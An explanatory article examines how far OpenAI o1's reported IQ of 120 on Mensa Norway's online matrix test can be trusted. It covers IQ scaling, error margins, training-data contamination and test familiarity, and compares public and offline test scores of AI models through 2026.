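# OpenAI o1's score of 120 on a Mensa IQ test: how far it can be trusted, and how familiarity and contamination inflate AI intelligence scores

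## IQ scores, matrix puzzles and language models

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score on a standardised mental test that shows how a person's result compares with other people's. Psychologists built the scale for people, but researchers and journalists now also give the tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In September 2024 the journalist Maxim Lott gave OpenAI's new model o1 a free online test by Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the society for people with high IQs, and reported a score of 120. Such a figure is an IQ-equivalent score, the IQ a person would get for the same number of right answers.

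### The IQ scale

The earliest IQs were true quotients. A tester divided a child's mental age by the child's age in years and multiplied by 100. Modern publishers have dropped the division and kept the name. They give a new test to a sample of people, the norm group, and set the group's average result at 100. They then count 15 points for every standard deviation (a measure of how widely the results spread) by which a person's result lies above or below that average:

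IQ = 100 + 15z, where z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the person's number of right answers, m is the norm group's average and s is its standard deviation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a norm group averages 20 right answers out of 35, with a standard deviation of 6. A person with 28 right answers is 8 above the average, so z = 8/6 = 1.33 and the IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.33 = 120. The same 28 answers would earn a lower IQ against a stronger norm group. If that group averaged 23 with the same standard deviation, z would be 0.83 and the IQ about 112.

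Publishers convert raw results so that IQs in the norm group follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. On that curve, an IQ of 120 (z = 1.33) is at about the 91st percentile, so roughly one person in eleven scores higher.

| IQ | z | Percentile | Share of people scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −1 | 16th | 84% |
| 100 | 0 | 50th | 50% |
| 115 | 1 | 84th | 16% |
| 120 | 1.33 | 91st | 9% |
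| 130 | 2 | 98th | 2.3% |
| 145 | 3 | 99.9th | 0.13% |

An IQ is thus a rank, and it makes no sense to call someone with an IQ of 120 a fifth more intelligent than someone with 100. Equal steps on the scale also cover different numbers of people. Going from 100 to 110 moves a person past about a quarter of the population, while going from 130 to 140 moves them past fewer than 2%. The rank is also approximate. The same person's scores on two well-made tests can differ by ten points or more, so psychologists report a range around a score.

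### The general factor and what matrix puzzles measure

Psychologists are interested in how people rank on a set of puzzles because, as Charles Spearman found in 1904, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviews the replications since. The largest is John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies, every one of which showed positive correlations between scores. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with a single quantity, the general factor or g, which accounted for around 40% of the differences between people in Carroll's data, sometimes more. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60%.

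The considerable remainder comes partly from broad domains such as memory or speed, partly from the particular skills that one test demands, and partly from error, which includes, as Deary and colleagues note, having a good day. So even in people, a single test score reflects both general ability and skill at that kind of test.

Nobody knows what produces g. The usual view is that it reflects a real attribute that differs between people and makes their scores on different tests rise and fall together. Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without such an attribute, for instance if every test drew on many small mental processes and any two tests shared some of them. The dispute matters little to schools and employers, because the correlations hold either way and the scores predict outcomes both at school and at work. It matters more for a machine, because the correlations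 were found in people, and a program that works differently might not show them.

The best way to estimate g, the general factor, is to give someone a battery of diverse tests and extract what the results have in common. A quicker way is to use one kind of question on which scores follow g closely, and psychologists have used matrix puzzles for this since John Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938. Koch, Spinath and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank*, count them among the most prominent formats in intelligence testing. Matrix tests don't examine vocabulary or memory for stories, but psychologists can infer something about those abilities from the scores because the abilities go together in people. Extending this inference to a language model requires measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the underlying trait in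 the same way in two groups.

A matrix puzzle is a grid of shapes with one cell missing. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, the one that Lott used, begins with an easy example that has nine cells and six possible answers labelled A to F. All the shapes are black, and each row repeats a single shape, so the missing piece must be black and match the other two shapes in its row. Only option B does. The 35 scored puzzles get progressively harder, and the time limit is 25 minutes. Each right answer earns one point and wrong answers lose none, so with six options per puzzle, blind guessing would score about six points. The test gives an IQ score between 85 and 145, which Mensa Norway describes as an indication and no substitute for a professional test.

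Harder matrix puzzles use less obvious rules, or several at once. *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions* describes one in which the symbols in the first two cells of a row add up to the contents of the third. People mainly solve such puzzles either by working out the rules, building the missing cell in their heads and looking for it among the options, or by eliminating the options that do not fit. Those who build the answer tend to score higher, and their scores are better measures of g. A right answer alone does not show which method someone used.

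Matrix puzzles are appealing largely because they require no special knowledge. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, which introduces a newer matrix test, defines the ability they test, fluid reasoning, as finding the underlying rules or patterns in novel situations. People who are good at it can solve such problems without relying on prior knowledge or habits. A matrix test therefore partly measures how well someone handles unfamiliar problems. Someone who has already learned the usual rules (shapes that rotate, rows that add up, colours that alternate) has an easier task than someone who must discover them, even on the same puzzle.

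### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the parameters encode regularities ranging from spelling and grammar to common patterns of argument. They can also encode particular passages that occurred often enough in the training text. Developers usually then train the model on questions and good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it.

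Any ability a language model has to solve matrix puzzles comes from the training data and the adjustments, since programmers never write in a procedure for them. It is hard to tell from outside how much of that ability is general skill and how much is memory of something similar.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's first was o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes o1's abilities to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a reward. Through this training, o1 became better at splitting hard steps into simpler ones, correcting its mistakes and changing approach when one failed. Its accuracy rose with more of this training and with more computation on each question. On the 2024 papers of AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American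 high school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

Written steps can help a model solve a matrix puzzle by letting it propose a rule from the first row, try it on the second and drop it if it fails. But the steps can also follow a routine learned in training. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known set of grid puzzles for AI systems, argues that o1 makes fewer mistakes where its training data already contained many examples of the right sequence of steps. It describes this as a move from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". OpenAI had published few details of the training, so this was an informed interpretation of the results. If it is right, o1 could do well on a familiar type of puzzle without having seen the particular one before.

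The name o1 covers more than one model. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller, cheaper model called o1-mini. OpenAI (2024) called the release an early preview and noted that it did not yet accept uploaded images, which matters for a test made of pictures. The full o1 followed on 5 December 2024, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate* (2024) lists reasoning about images among its improvements. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* announced a $200-a-month subscription that included "o1 pro mode", a version that uses more computation for each answer. A member of the public who tested "o1" in September 2024 was therefore using the preview or the mini version. The preview was much weaker than the full model in some subjects. In the September figures, it solved 45% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, 30 percentage points fewer than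 the full model.

### Three kinds of prior exposure

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can occur when a model is trained on much of the public web. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, write that it leads to overly optimistic estimates of what a model can do. A remembered answer to a matrix puzzle is evidence only of memory, so an IQ-equivalent score that rested on such answers would fall if the model were given new puzzles of the same difficulty. Developers try to prevent contamination by searching their data for passages that match test questions. When OpenAI checked GPT-4, it treated a shared run of 50 characters as contamination.

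Such a search misses reworded questions. In one maths problem used by Yang and colleagues, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. In the reworded version the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three, but the numbers and the answer ($18) are the same. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, a fairly small open model, on rewordings of a whole test of such problems, and its accuracy on the original test rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Variant contamination is the presence of such rewordings, or other near copies of test questions, in the training data. For a matrix puzzle, the near copy might be the same grid with stars in place of triangles or, if the model receives the puzzle in words, another person's description of the same picture. A score gained in this way would stay high if the questions changed slightly, but would give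 little indication of how well the model handles a new rule.

Near copies are also hard to remove. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that share a test question's logic but word it differently. They found at least one for every problem in a widely used programming test. When they applied the filters that developers commonly use, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies.

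Test familiarity is skill gained by practising a type of question without having seen the actual test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) consider such practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than cheating. It can still raise scores substantially. Among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by 7 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 19 on one of school mathematics. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on the relevant type of question, the newer models' lead almost disappeared.

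A model with this kind of practice can solve matrix puzzles, including new ones, so its score accurately measures that skill. The score is a more doubtful measure of general ability, because that inference relies on the puzzles being novel to the test-taker. The comparison with people is also less reliable if the norm group had much less practice. Keeping the questions off the internet protects well against contamination and partly against near copies, but not against familiarity.

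Contamination and familiarity overlap in practice. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on near copies of half the questions in a reasoning test called MuSR. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86 and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half that the copies did not cover. Accuracy did not change on a related test of detective stories, but this is weak evidence against transfer because the model started barely above chance. In programming, training on near copies of one test's questions raised the score on a different test from 55% to 67%. Near copies can therefore produce something that looks like familiarity, a skill that extends to unseen questions of the same style and may or may not extend further. Doing well on unpublished matrix puzzles shows that a model did not simply recall those answers, but a different kind of test is needed to find out how far the skill extends.

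## How o1 came to be scored at 120

Lott developed his method of testing chatbots six months before OpenAI released o1. His website, TrackingAI, already gave chatbots a political survey every day, and early in 2024 he began giving them IQ tests too. At first he showed them matrix puzzles as pictures, and they failed several tests. Reading GPT-4's answers, Lott noticed that it sometimes reasoned correctly about a puzzle but picked the wrong option because it had misread the image. A low score could therefore come from bad reasoning or from misreading the images.

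### From pictures to words

To separate the two, Lott rewrote all 35 puzzles of the public test in words. He explains in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) that he wanted each description to be so precise that a smart blind person could, in theory, draw the puzzle from it. For the easy example at the start of the test, the description would give the grid's size, the shape and colour in each of the eight filled cells, the position of the empty cell, and the six options, A to F. The model reads the text and answers with a letter. A puzzle in this form is a verbalised item. Its writer has already decided which features of the picture are worth mentioning, while someone looking at the original has to decide that alone.

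Lott gave every chatbot the whole set twice and averaged the results to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers out of 35, which corresponds to an IQ of 85. This was its first usable score, because Mensa Norway gives no result below 85. Anthropic's Claude 3 became the first chatbot to score above 100.

For models that did worse than GPT-4, Lott had to extend the scale himself. He noticed that each right answer near the bottom was worth three IQ points, so he kept subtracting at that rate, though he acknowledged that this wasn't standard practice. He also simulated a million test-takers who guessed every answer, and listed the share of them that each chatbot beat. GPT-4 easily did better than chance. It got 26 of 70 questions right over two runs, while a blind guesser would average fewer than 12, with a typical variation of about three.

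Models made little further progress on the test until September 2024, when Lott gave it to o1. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly, which gave the score of 120. It also found a subtle pattern in one difficult puzzle and explained it well, so at least that answer was not a lucky guess. Lott then tried the models on his offline test. All of them did worse, although the newsletter What's brewing in AI reported that o1 kept a large lead. The Deep Dive therefore put the IQ of the best AI between 100 and 120, but most headlines used only the upper figure.

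The reports call the model "o1", but OpenAI had not yet released the full o1. The score of 120 therefore came from an early version, almost certainly o1-preview, the larger of the two then available.

### The missing norm group

Turning 25 right answers into an IQ requires a norm group, the people whose results set the scale. Mensa Norway gives 100 as the population average on its test page but does not say who was in the norm group, how many people there were, or when they took the test. It collects anonymised results from visitors for statistics. If it used such results to set the scale, the norm group consists of people who went looking for an IQ test, and they may well be better at puzzles than the general population. A given number of right answers would then earn a lower IQ than it should.

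Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* describes the online test as similar to the organisation's supervised test and suitable for practice. The supervised test costs 500 kroner and is open to anyone over 16, and Mensa Norway offers membership to those who score in the top 2% of the population. Online scores are harder to interpret because some visitors are practising while others are seeing such puzzles for the first time, and the scale does not distinguish between them.

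The scale was also made for the picture version of the test, which gives people about 43 seconds per puzzle to take in the shapes and find the rule. Lott applied the same scale to his verbal version. It is unclear whether people would find the descriptions easier or harder than the pictures, so a model's 25 right answers may not be equivalent to a person's 25.

### From right answers to IQ points

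Even without the official conversion table, the two published results give a good idea of the scale. Between GPT-4 and o1 there are 12 right answers and 35 IQ points, which makes 2.9 points per answer and agrees with the three that Lott observed. As a rule of thumb:

IQ ≈ 120 + 3 × (right answers − 25)

We can also use the rule to guess how the unnamed norm group scored. A standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so at three points per right answer it equals five right answers. An IQ of 100 is 20 points below o1's score, or nearly seven right answers, so the average person would get about 18 out of 35. These figures assume that every right answer adds the same number of points. That may not be true of the real table, especially near the ends, where a publisher has few test-takers to base scores on.

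A blind guesser gets 35/6, or 5.83, questions right on average. That is 7.17 fewer than GPT-4's 13, so the expected score is 85 − 3 × 7.17 = 63.5, as Lott reports. He warns readers to treat this score as the baseline, since a chatbot can get it just by replying with a letter.

Later writers have often ignored this warning. In June 2025, the blog Mr Branding (2025) reproduced a TrackingAI ranking in which two models that received the puzzles as pictures, GPT-4 Omni Vision and Grok-3 Think Vision, scored 63 and 62. The blog said that such scores in a person would reflect severe limitations in pattern recognition. A person who scores 63 on a professional IQ test has serious difficulties but can usually solve the easier puzzles. The two models did no better than chance, so their scores are no evidence that they could solve any.

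Guessing also contributes a little to the higher scores. If a model solves some puzzles and guesses blindly at the rest, 25 right answers most likely consist of 23 solved puzzles and two lucky guesses among the remaining 12. GPT-4's 13 would consist of fewer than nine solved and more than four guessed correctly. This does not mean that o1's IQ-equivalent score needs correcting, because people guess too. Mensa Norway advises them to guess when unsure, and the scale presumably allows for it.

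### The margin of error

Chance affects more than the guesses. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can solve a puzzle on one run and miss it on the next. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that o1 had the same chance of answering each puzzle correctly, 25/35 or 0.714, and that each answer was independent of the others. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, then follows from the binomial formula:

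√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(35 × 0.714 × 0.286) ≈ 2.7 right answers

At three points per answer, this comes to a standard error of 8 IQ points. The 95% range is about two standard errors either side of 120, from 104 to 136. The Deep Dive announced in its headline that o1 was smarter than nine out of ten people, but on this estimate the share could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 99%.

The formula overstates the error because it is based on equal chances for every puzzle, when the puzzles get harder as the test goes on. If o1 were certain to solve 19 puzzles, had an even chance on 12 and had no chance on the last four, it would still average 25, but only 12 answers could vary between runs. The standard error would then shrink to √(12 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.7 right answers, or about 5 IQ points. Averaging two runs, as Lott did in March, would also reduce the formula's standard error from 8 IQ points to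 just under 6, and averaging seven would reduce it to 3. The Deep Dive does not mention how many runs o1's 25 right answers were based on.

In another respect the formula is too optimistic. It treats mistakes as independent when they come in clusters, and so it understates how much the score might change on another test of the same difficulty. A model that has never learned that overlapping shapes can cancel each other out will probably miss every puzzle built on that rule, and a badly written description can make it miss the same puzzle on every run. Repeated runs show how consistent a model is on the same 35 descriptions, but a different set of 35 puzzles might rely more heavily on rules that the model handles badly.

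o1 still did much better than GPT-4. Their scores were 35 points apart, while chance alone would typically make two single runs differ by about 12. The score of 120 is much less certain. An error of 8 points could put o1 at 112, a little above average, or at 128, close to the entry level for Mensa.

### Public-test scores since 2024

TrackingAI has continued to give the public test to new models, and since at least 2025 it has published the average of each model's seven latest runs. In April 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 136, as CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported. By the rule of thumb, that is about 30 right answers. It was also the first score above Mensa's top-2% threshold of about 131. CryptoSlate pointed out that TrackingAI had not released any measure of how much the seven runs varied, or enough detail about its prompts and its conversion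 to IQ for others to repeat the test.

CryptoSlate's account of the prompts is probably mistaken. In it, a model receives a statement, chooses one of four replies from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and justifies the choice in two to five sentences. But a matrix puzzle has six lettered options and no statement to agree or disagree with. The description fits TrackingAI's political survey much better, so it is a poor guide to how the site words its IQ questions or handles a model that fails to pick an answer.

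Because the average covers only recent runs, a model's published score can change after its release. The score for o3 changed only slightly, from 135 in early June 2025 in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) to 133 by July in Electronics360's *How smart are AI models?* (2025). One more mistake per run lowers the score by three points, so chance can easily explain a drop of two.

o1 Pro's score changed far more. CryptoSlate reported it as 122 in April 2025, but eight weeks later it was 102 in the table that the blog Mr Branding reproduced. A blog is a weak source for a change this large, but its figure for o3 matches the one in Electronics360, which suggests that it copied the table correctly. The score for the picture version of o1 Pro also fell, from 86 to 79.

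A loss of 20 points means nearly seven fewer right answers per run. If both scores are averages over seven runs, they would typically differ by four or five points by chance, according to the binomial formula, so luck is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI may have altered the model, or TrackingAI may have changed how it asked the questions or counted failed replies.

*IQ of AI* (Dogra, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's score rose from 95 in April 2025 to 109 in December. Over the same months, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from 106 to 107. Meta has published Llama's parameters, so that model stays the same, whereas OpenAI can update GPT-4o without changing its name. Llama's steady score makes it more likely that GPT-4o changed and the test did not. However, this is only one comparison, and it does not explain why o1 Pro got worse.

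In April 2025, o1 Pro, the most powerful version of o1, scored only two points above the preview's September 2024 score of 120, and by June it was 18 points below the preview's score. On the AIME mathematics problems, the full o1 had beaten the preview by 30 percentage points. Either the extra ability made little difference to matrix puzzles, or the public test is too imprecise to show it.

By December 2025, the leading models had outscored o3. Dogra lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 and both GPT-5.2 Thinking and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 141. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 150 in April 2026.

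| Date | Model | Score | Right answers out of 35 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | 13 | *AIs ranked by IQ* |
| September 2024 | o1 (early version) | 120 | 25 | The Deep Dive |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | about 30 (estimate) | CryptoSlate |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | about 34 (estimate) | Dogra |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | about 35 (estimate) | CryptoSlate |

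Other reports from the same spring give a lower top score. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) lists two models tied for first at 145, xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the picture version of GPT-5.4 Pro. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) dates this ranking to April as well. The text version's average may have fallen in the meantime, or the ranking may have left it out. The score may also have been capped, because Mensa Norway's scale ends at 145.

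TrackingAI's scores are also easy to confuse with those of AI IQ, an unrelated website by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) explains that Shea's site uses models' results on 12 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and programming, not an IQ test. The site converts each result to an IQ with curves that Shea calibrated by hand, then averages the results across four areas. In May 2026 its highest score was about 136, for GPT-5.5. This matches o3's public-test score from a year earlier only by coincidence, and does not mean that the two models are equally capable.

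### Scores above the top of the scale

The scores of 147 and 150 are above Mensa Norway's range, which runs from 85 to 145. A person who solved all 35 puzzles would get 145, so TrackingAI must have extended the scale upwards, presumably in the way that Lott had extended it downwards in 2024. The arithmetic supports this explanation. A perfect paper has ten more right answers than o1 had, which would raise its score from 120 to 150 at three points each, or to 149 at the slightly lower rate of 2.9 points.

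If so, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved practically every puzzle on every recent run. That is impressive, but the IQ attached to it has little meaning. CryptoSlate said that a score of 150 is higher than 99.96% of all people's, which is correct for a normal curve. Using the curve this way assumes that someone has measured people at that level. In a norm group of 10,000, only about 13 people would score above 145 and about four above 150. A publisher would need a very large sample and much harder puzzles to tell the two levels apart, and Mensa Norway's test is not designed to do that.

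A perfect score also leaves no room to measure improvement, since a model better than GPT-5.4 Pro would get 150 too. A three-point difference between two leading models comes down to one puzzle. Reporters have begun to focus on other tests. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared in July 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 led its report, *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), with the offline test. About the public one, it mentioned only that models had long passed 140.

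After testing o1, Lott wrote, "We should start seeing AIs breaking 140 IQ in 2026," according to The Deep Dive. By the rule of thumb, that would take about 32 right answers, seven more than o1 got. Dogra's ranking of 20 December 2025 already had three models above 140, so the forecast came true slightly early on the public test. On the offline test, the best score 凤凰网 reported in July 2026 was 136.

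## Scores on questions that were never published

A held-out test uses questions that the tester keeps off the internet, and so out of developers' training data. If a model does better on public questions than on unseen ones of the same difficulty, the reason may be that its training data included the public questions or close copies of them. Lott's offline test applies this idea to the kind of matrix puzzle on which o1 scored 120.

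The comparison needs two sets of equal difficulty, and the natural way to check this is to give both sets to people. Any gap that people show comes from the questions or the scoring, so the tester should subtract it from the model's gap:

effect of exposure ≈ (model's public score − model's offline score) − (people's public score − people's offline score)

Suppose a model scores 120 on the public set and 100 on the offline one, while a group of people averages 104 and 98 (all invented figures). The model's gap is 20 points and the people's is 6, so exposure to the public questions could explain the other 14. If the people's gap were also 20, there would be no extra gap to explain. Exposure isn't the only possible explanation for the 14 points, because the two sets may differ in a way that affects models but not people. For example, if the items are verbalised for the model, the descriptions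 may be clearer in one set than in the other, which wouldn't affect people who see the pictures.

### Lott's offline test

The Deep Dive credits Lott with creating the offline questions and keeping them out of AI training data. CryptoSlate, writing seven months later, describes the test as "curated" by TrackingAI, so Lott may not have written every question. It says the test has 100 pattern-recognition questions, nearly three times as many as the public test, but o1 may have taken a shorter version in 2024. TrackingAI averages the seven latest runs, as it does for the public test, and sets the human average at 100.

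Neither outlet explains how Lott matched the difficulty of the two tests, or which people's results set that average. CryptoSlate described the offline test as harder in an April 2026 report. If a norm group has taken that test, harder questions would not lower the models' IQ scores, because the group would also get fewer answers right and the conversion to IQ would account for that. If TrackingAI instead borrowed a scale from another test or set one by judgement, harder questions would lower every model's score.

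The press reports also leave out o1's offline score. The Deep Dive gives only a combined range of 100 to 120 for the best AI. Since 120 is the public score, 100 is presumably the offline one, perhaps rounded. This is consistent with the 107 that o1 Pro, a stronger version, scored offline in April 2025. The early o1 that Lott tested therefore probably scored close to 100 on unseen puzzles, which is the human average rather than the 91st percentile.

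### The gaps of April 2025

CryptoSlate's report on o3 gives both scores for four models.

| Model | Public test | Offline test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |

The average gap is about 19 points. o3's score drops from the top 1% of people to the top 14%. CryptoSlate suggested this might be because o3 was better suited to the structure of the Mensa test or had already been exposed to the questions.

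Chance variation between runs is too small to explain most of these gaps. The binomial formula gives a seven-run average on the public test a standard error of about 3 IQ points. If the offline scale covers a similar range of IQs with its 100 questions, each question is worth about one point, and the standard error is about 1.8. The standard error of the difference is then √(3² + 1.8²) = 3.5 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap above 7. Only Llama's gap of 9 is close to that. The formula may somewhat understate the variation, though. In early June 2025 Voronoi (2025) listed Claude 4 Sonnet at 127 on the public test, and about a week later Mr Branding listed it at 118.

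Harder questions or a badly set scale could explain a gap that all the models share. If all the offline scores were 15 points too low, o1 Pro's gap would disappear and o3's would shrink to 5 points. But a uniform shift cannot explain why GPT-4o lost 31 points and Llama only 9. Llama led GPT-4o by 11 points on the public test, or about four right answers, and by 33 points offline.

GPT-4o's offline score of 64 is almost exactly what a blind guesser would get on the public test. If low scores mean the same thing on the offline test, GPT-4o solved practically none of the unseen puzzles, although it had answered about 17 of the 35 public ones correctly. A model that remembered public answers but could solve few puzzles itself would produce this pattern. So would a model that could solve only easy puzzles, if the offline test had few of them. But Llama did only slightly better than GPT-4o on the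 public test, so a lack of easy puzzles should have lowered its score by far more than the 9 points it lost. GPT-4o may also have had a problem specific to the offline test, such as giving replies that TrackingAI could not read as a choice of letter.

o1 Pro is a warning against reading too much into a gap from a single month. Its public score had dropped to 102 by June, five points below its offline score in April. Someone who compared those two figures would conclude that o1 Pro did better on questions it had never seen.

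In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš used TrackingAI's scores up to September 2025 to argue for contamination. Older models still ranked fairly well on the public test, while nearly all the leaders on the offline test were recent, as one would expect if older models had seen the Mensa puzzles. But an easier public test would also produce this pattern, because it leaves strong models less room to pull ahead. Jaš also argued that public scores had risen faster, but by the paper's figures, scores on both tests rose by about 20 points in the last six months. The paper's trend lines also fit the record poorly, putting the best public score at 100 in December 2024, three months after o1 had scored 120.

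Contamination is therefore a plausible cause of GPT-4o's gap, but the gaps of o3 and o1 Pro could come largely from a harder test or a stricter scale. Giving both tests to the same volunteers could show how much of each gap comes from differences between the tests, but CryptoSlate and The Deep Dive mention no such trial.

### GSM1k, a matched twin of a public test

Researchers have made this comparison for school arithmetic, with much better controls. GSM8k is a public set of 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and by June 2024 the best models solved over 95% of its test questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a new test, GSM1k, to be as similar to GSM8k as possible. Their approach follows a 2019 study in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt well-known image-recognition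 tests to see whether programs did worse on the new pictures.

People wrote all the GSM1k problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems with the same number of solution steps, which the researchers used to estimate difficulty, and wrote a new one with that many steps. In one new problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share would give him a $24 profit. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final audit. Models find large numbers harder, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to make the answers in the two tests similar in size, leaving 1,205.

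They then checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four old and one new, and earned a reward for picking the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Over 1,205 attempts, that difference is within the range of chance.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from the old test and 4.36 from the new one, so the new problems were no harder and perhaps slightly easier.
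- Two early models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both tests. This is the weakest check, since models of that generation solve few such problems at all.

The second check, unlike Lott's test, also compares people's scores on the old and new problems. People did slightly better on the new ones, so any drop in a model's accuracy on them, if anything, understates the effect of exposure.

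Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The drop appeared in almost every size and release of Microsoft's Phi models and of the models from the French company Mistral. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Several Claude models did better on the new test, as one would expect if it was slightly easier.

Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models avoided a drop. Their developers might have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models might have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so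 a drop does not mean that a model can only recite answers.

Some of the drops had causes other than strict contamination, in which a model trains on the test questions. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test questions, assuming that a model assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical order. One of the largest drops belonged to a model that assigned the text a comparatively low probability. The researchers suspect that this model learned the right chains of reasoning for GSM8k in training without seeing the problems themselves. Developers can also fit a model to a test indirectly, by collecting similar training material or by releasing whichever version scores best. Conversely, the Llemma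 models showed hardly any drop, even though their published training data contained a few GSM8k problems.

The largest arithmetic drop, 8%, would be about three right answers on a 35-question IQ test, or 8 IQ points. The IQ-test gaps of o3, o1 Pro and GPT-4o are equivalent to 19%, 14% and 30% of the public test. If contamination alone caused these gaps, its effect would have to be roughly two to four times as strong as in the worst arithmetic case, even though OpenAI's earlier models showed almost no contamination in arithmetic. This makes it more likely that a harder test or a stricter scale accounts for part of the gaps.

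The comparison is limited, however, because a model that can solve 95% of new arithmetic problems gains almost nothing by remembering the old ones. o1 missed ten of Lott's 35 public puzzles, so a model at its level has much more to gain from memory. Zhang and colleagues also finished their tests in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared.

### o1's lead over its rivals

All the models that Lott tested in September 2024 scored lower on the offline test, but o1 stayed well ahead of the rest. This finding is more reliable than any single IQ score, because a strict scale or hard questions would affect every model on the same test. o1 was therefore better than its predecessors at matrix puzzles it had not seen, and remembered answers cannot explain its lead. In April 2025, the four models also ranked in the same order on both tests.

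The Deep Dive went further and took the lead as a sign of "a genuine advancement in reasoning capabilities". ARC Prize suggested a possible mechanism: writing out intermediate steps lets a model combine pieces of memorised routines to suit a new problem, whereas a model that answers in one go can only reapply those routines. It added that this way of adapting to novelty still has limits.

Results on other questions support the same conclusion. In August 2023 the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson gave GPT-4, with plug-ins for calculation, 105 mathematics and science problems that they had written themselves. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, repeated the exercise with o1-preview and found that it did significantly better, but was still well short of perfect and often failed at spatial reasoning. By then the problems were no longer strictly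 unseen, because Davis and Aaronson had reported on them a year earlier.

None of this supports the figure of 120 in particular. o1 could have led its rivals by the same margin with an offline score of 100, and its lead might come partly from more practice with this type of puzzle.

### Offline scores up to 2026

The best offline score has since risen by about 20 points. o3 scored 116 in April 2025, and Jaš put the leading score at about 125 in September. Parsers VC's *Next-Gen AI* (2025) reported 127 for both GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro in December. The report is not a strong source, but the score of 141 it gives both models on the public test matches Dogra's list.

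In July 2026, several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test, including the one that receives the puzzles as pictures. According to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), they were the first models to pass 130. Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable scored 130, and the next group scored between 117 and 123. On the normal curve, 2.3% of people reach 130, not the roughly 1% that 凤凰网 reported. ETtoday's headline is correct that a score of 136 is higher than 99% of people's.

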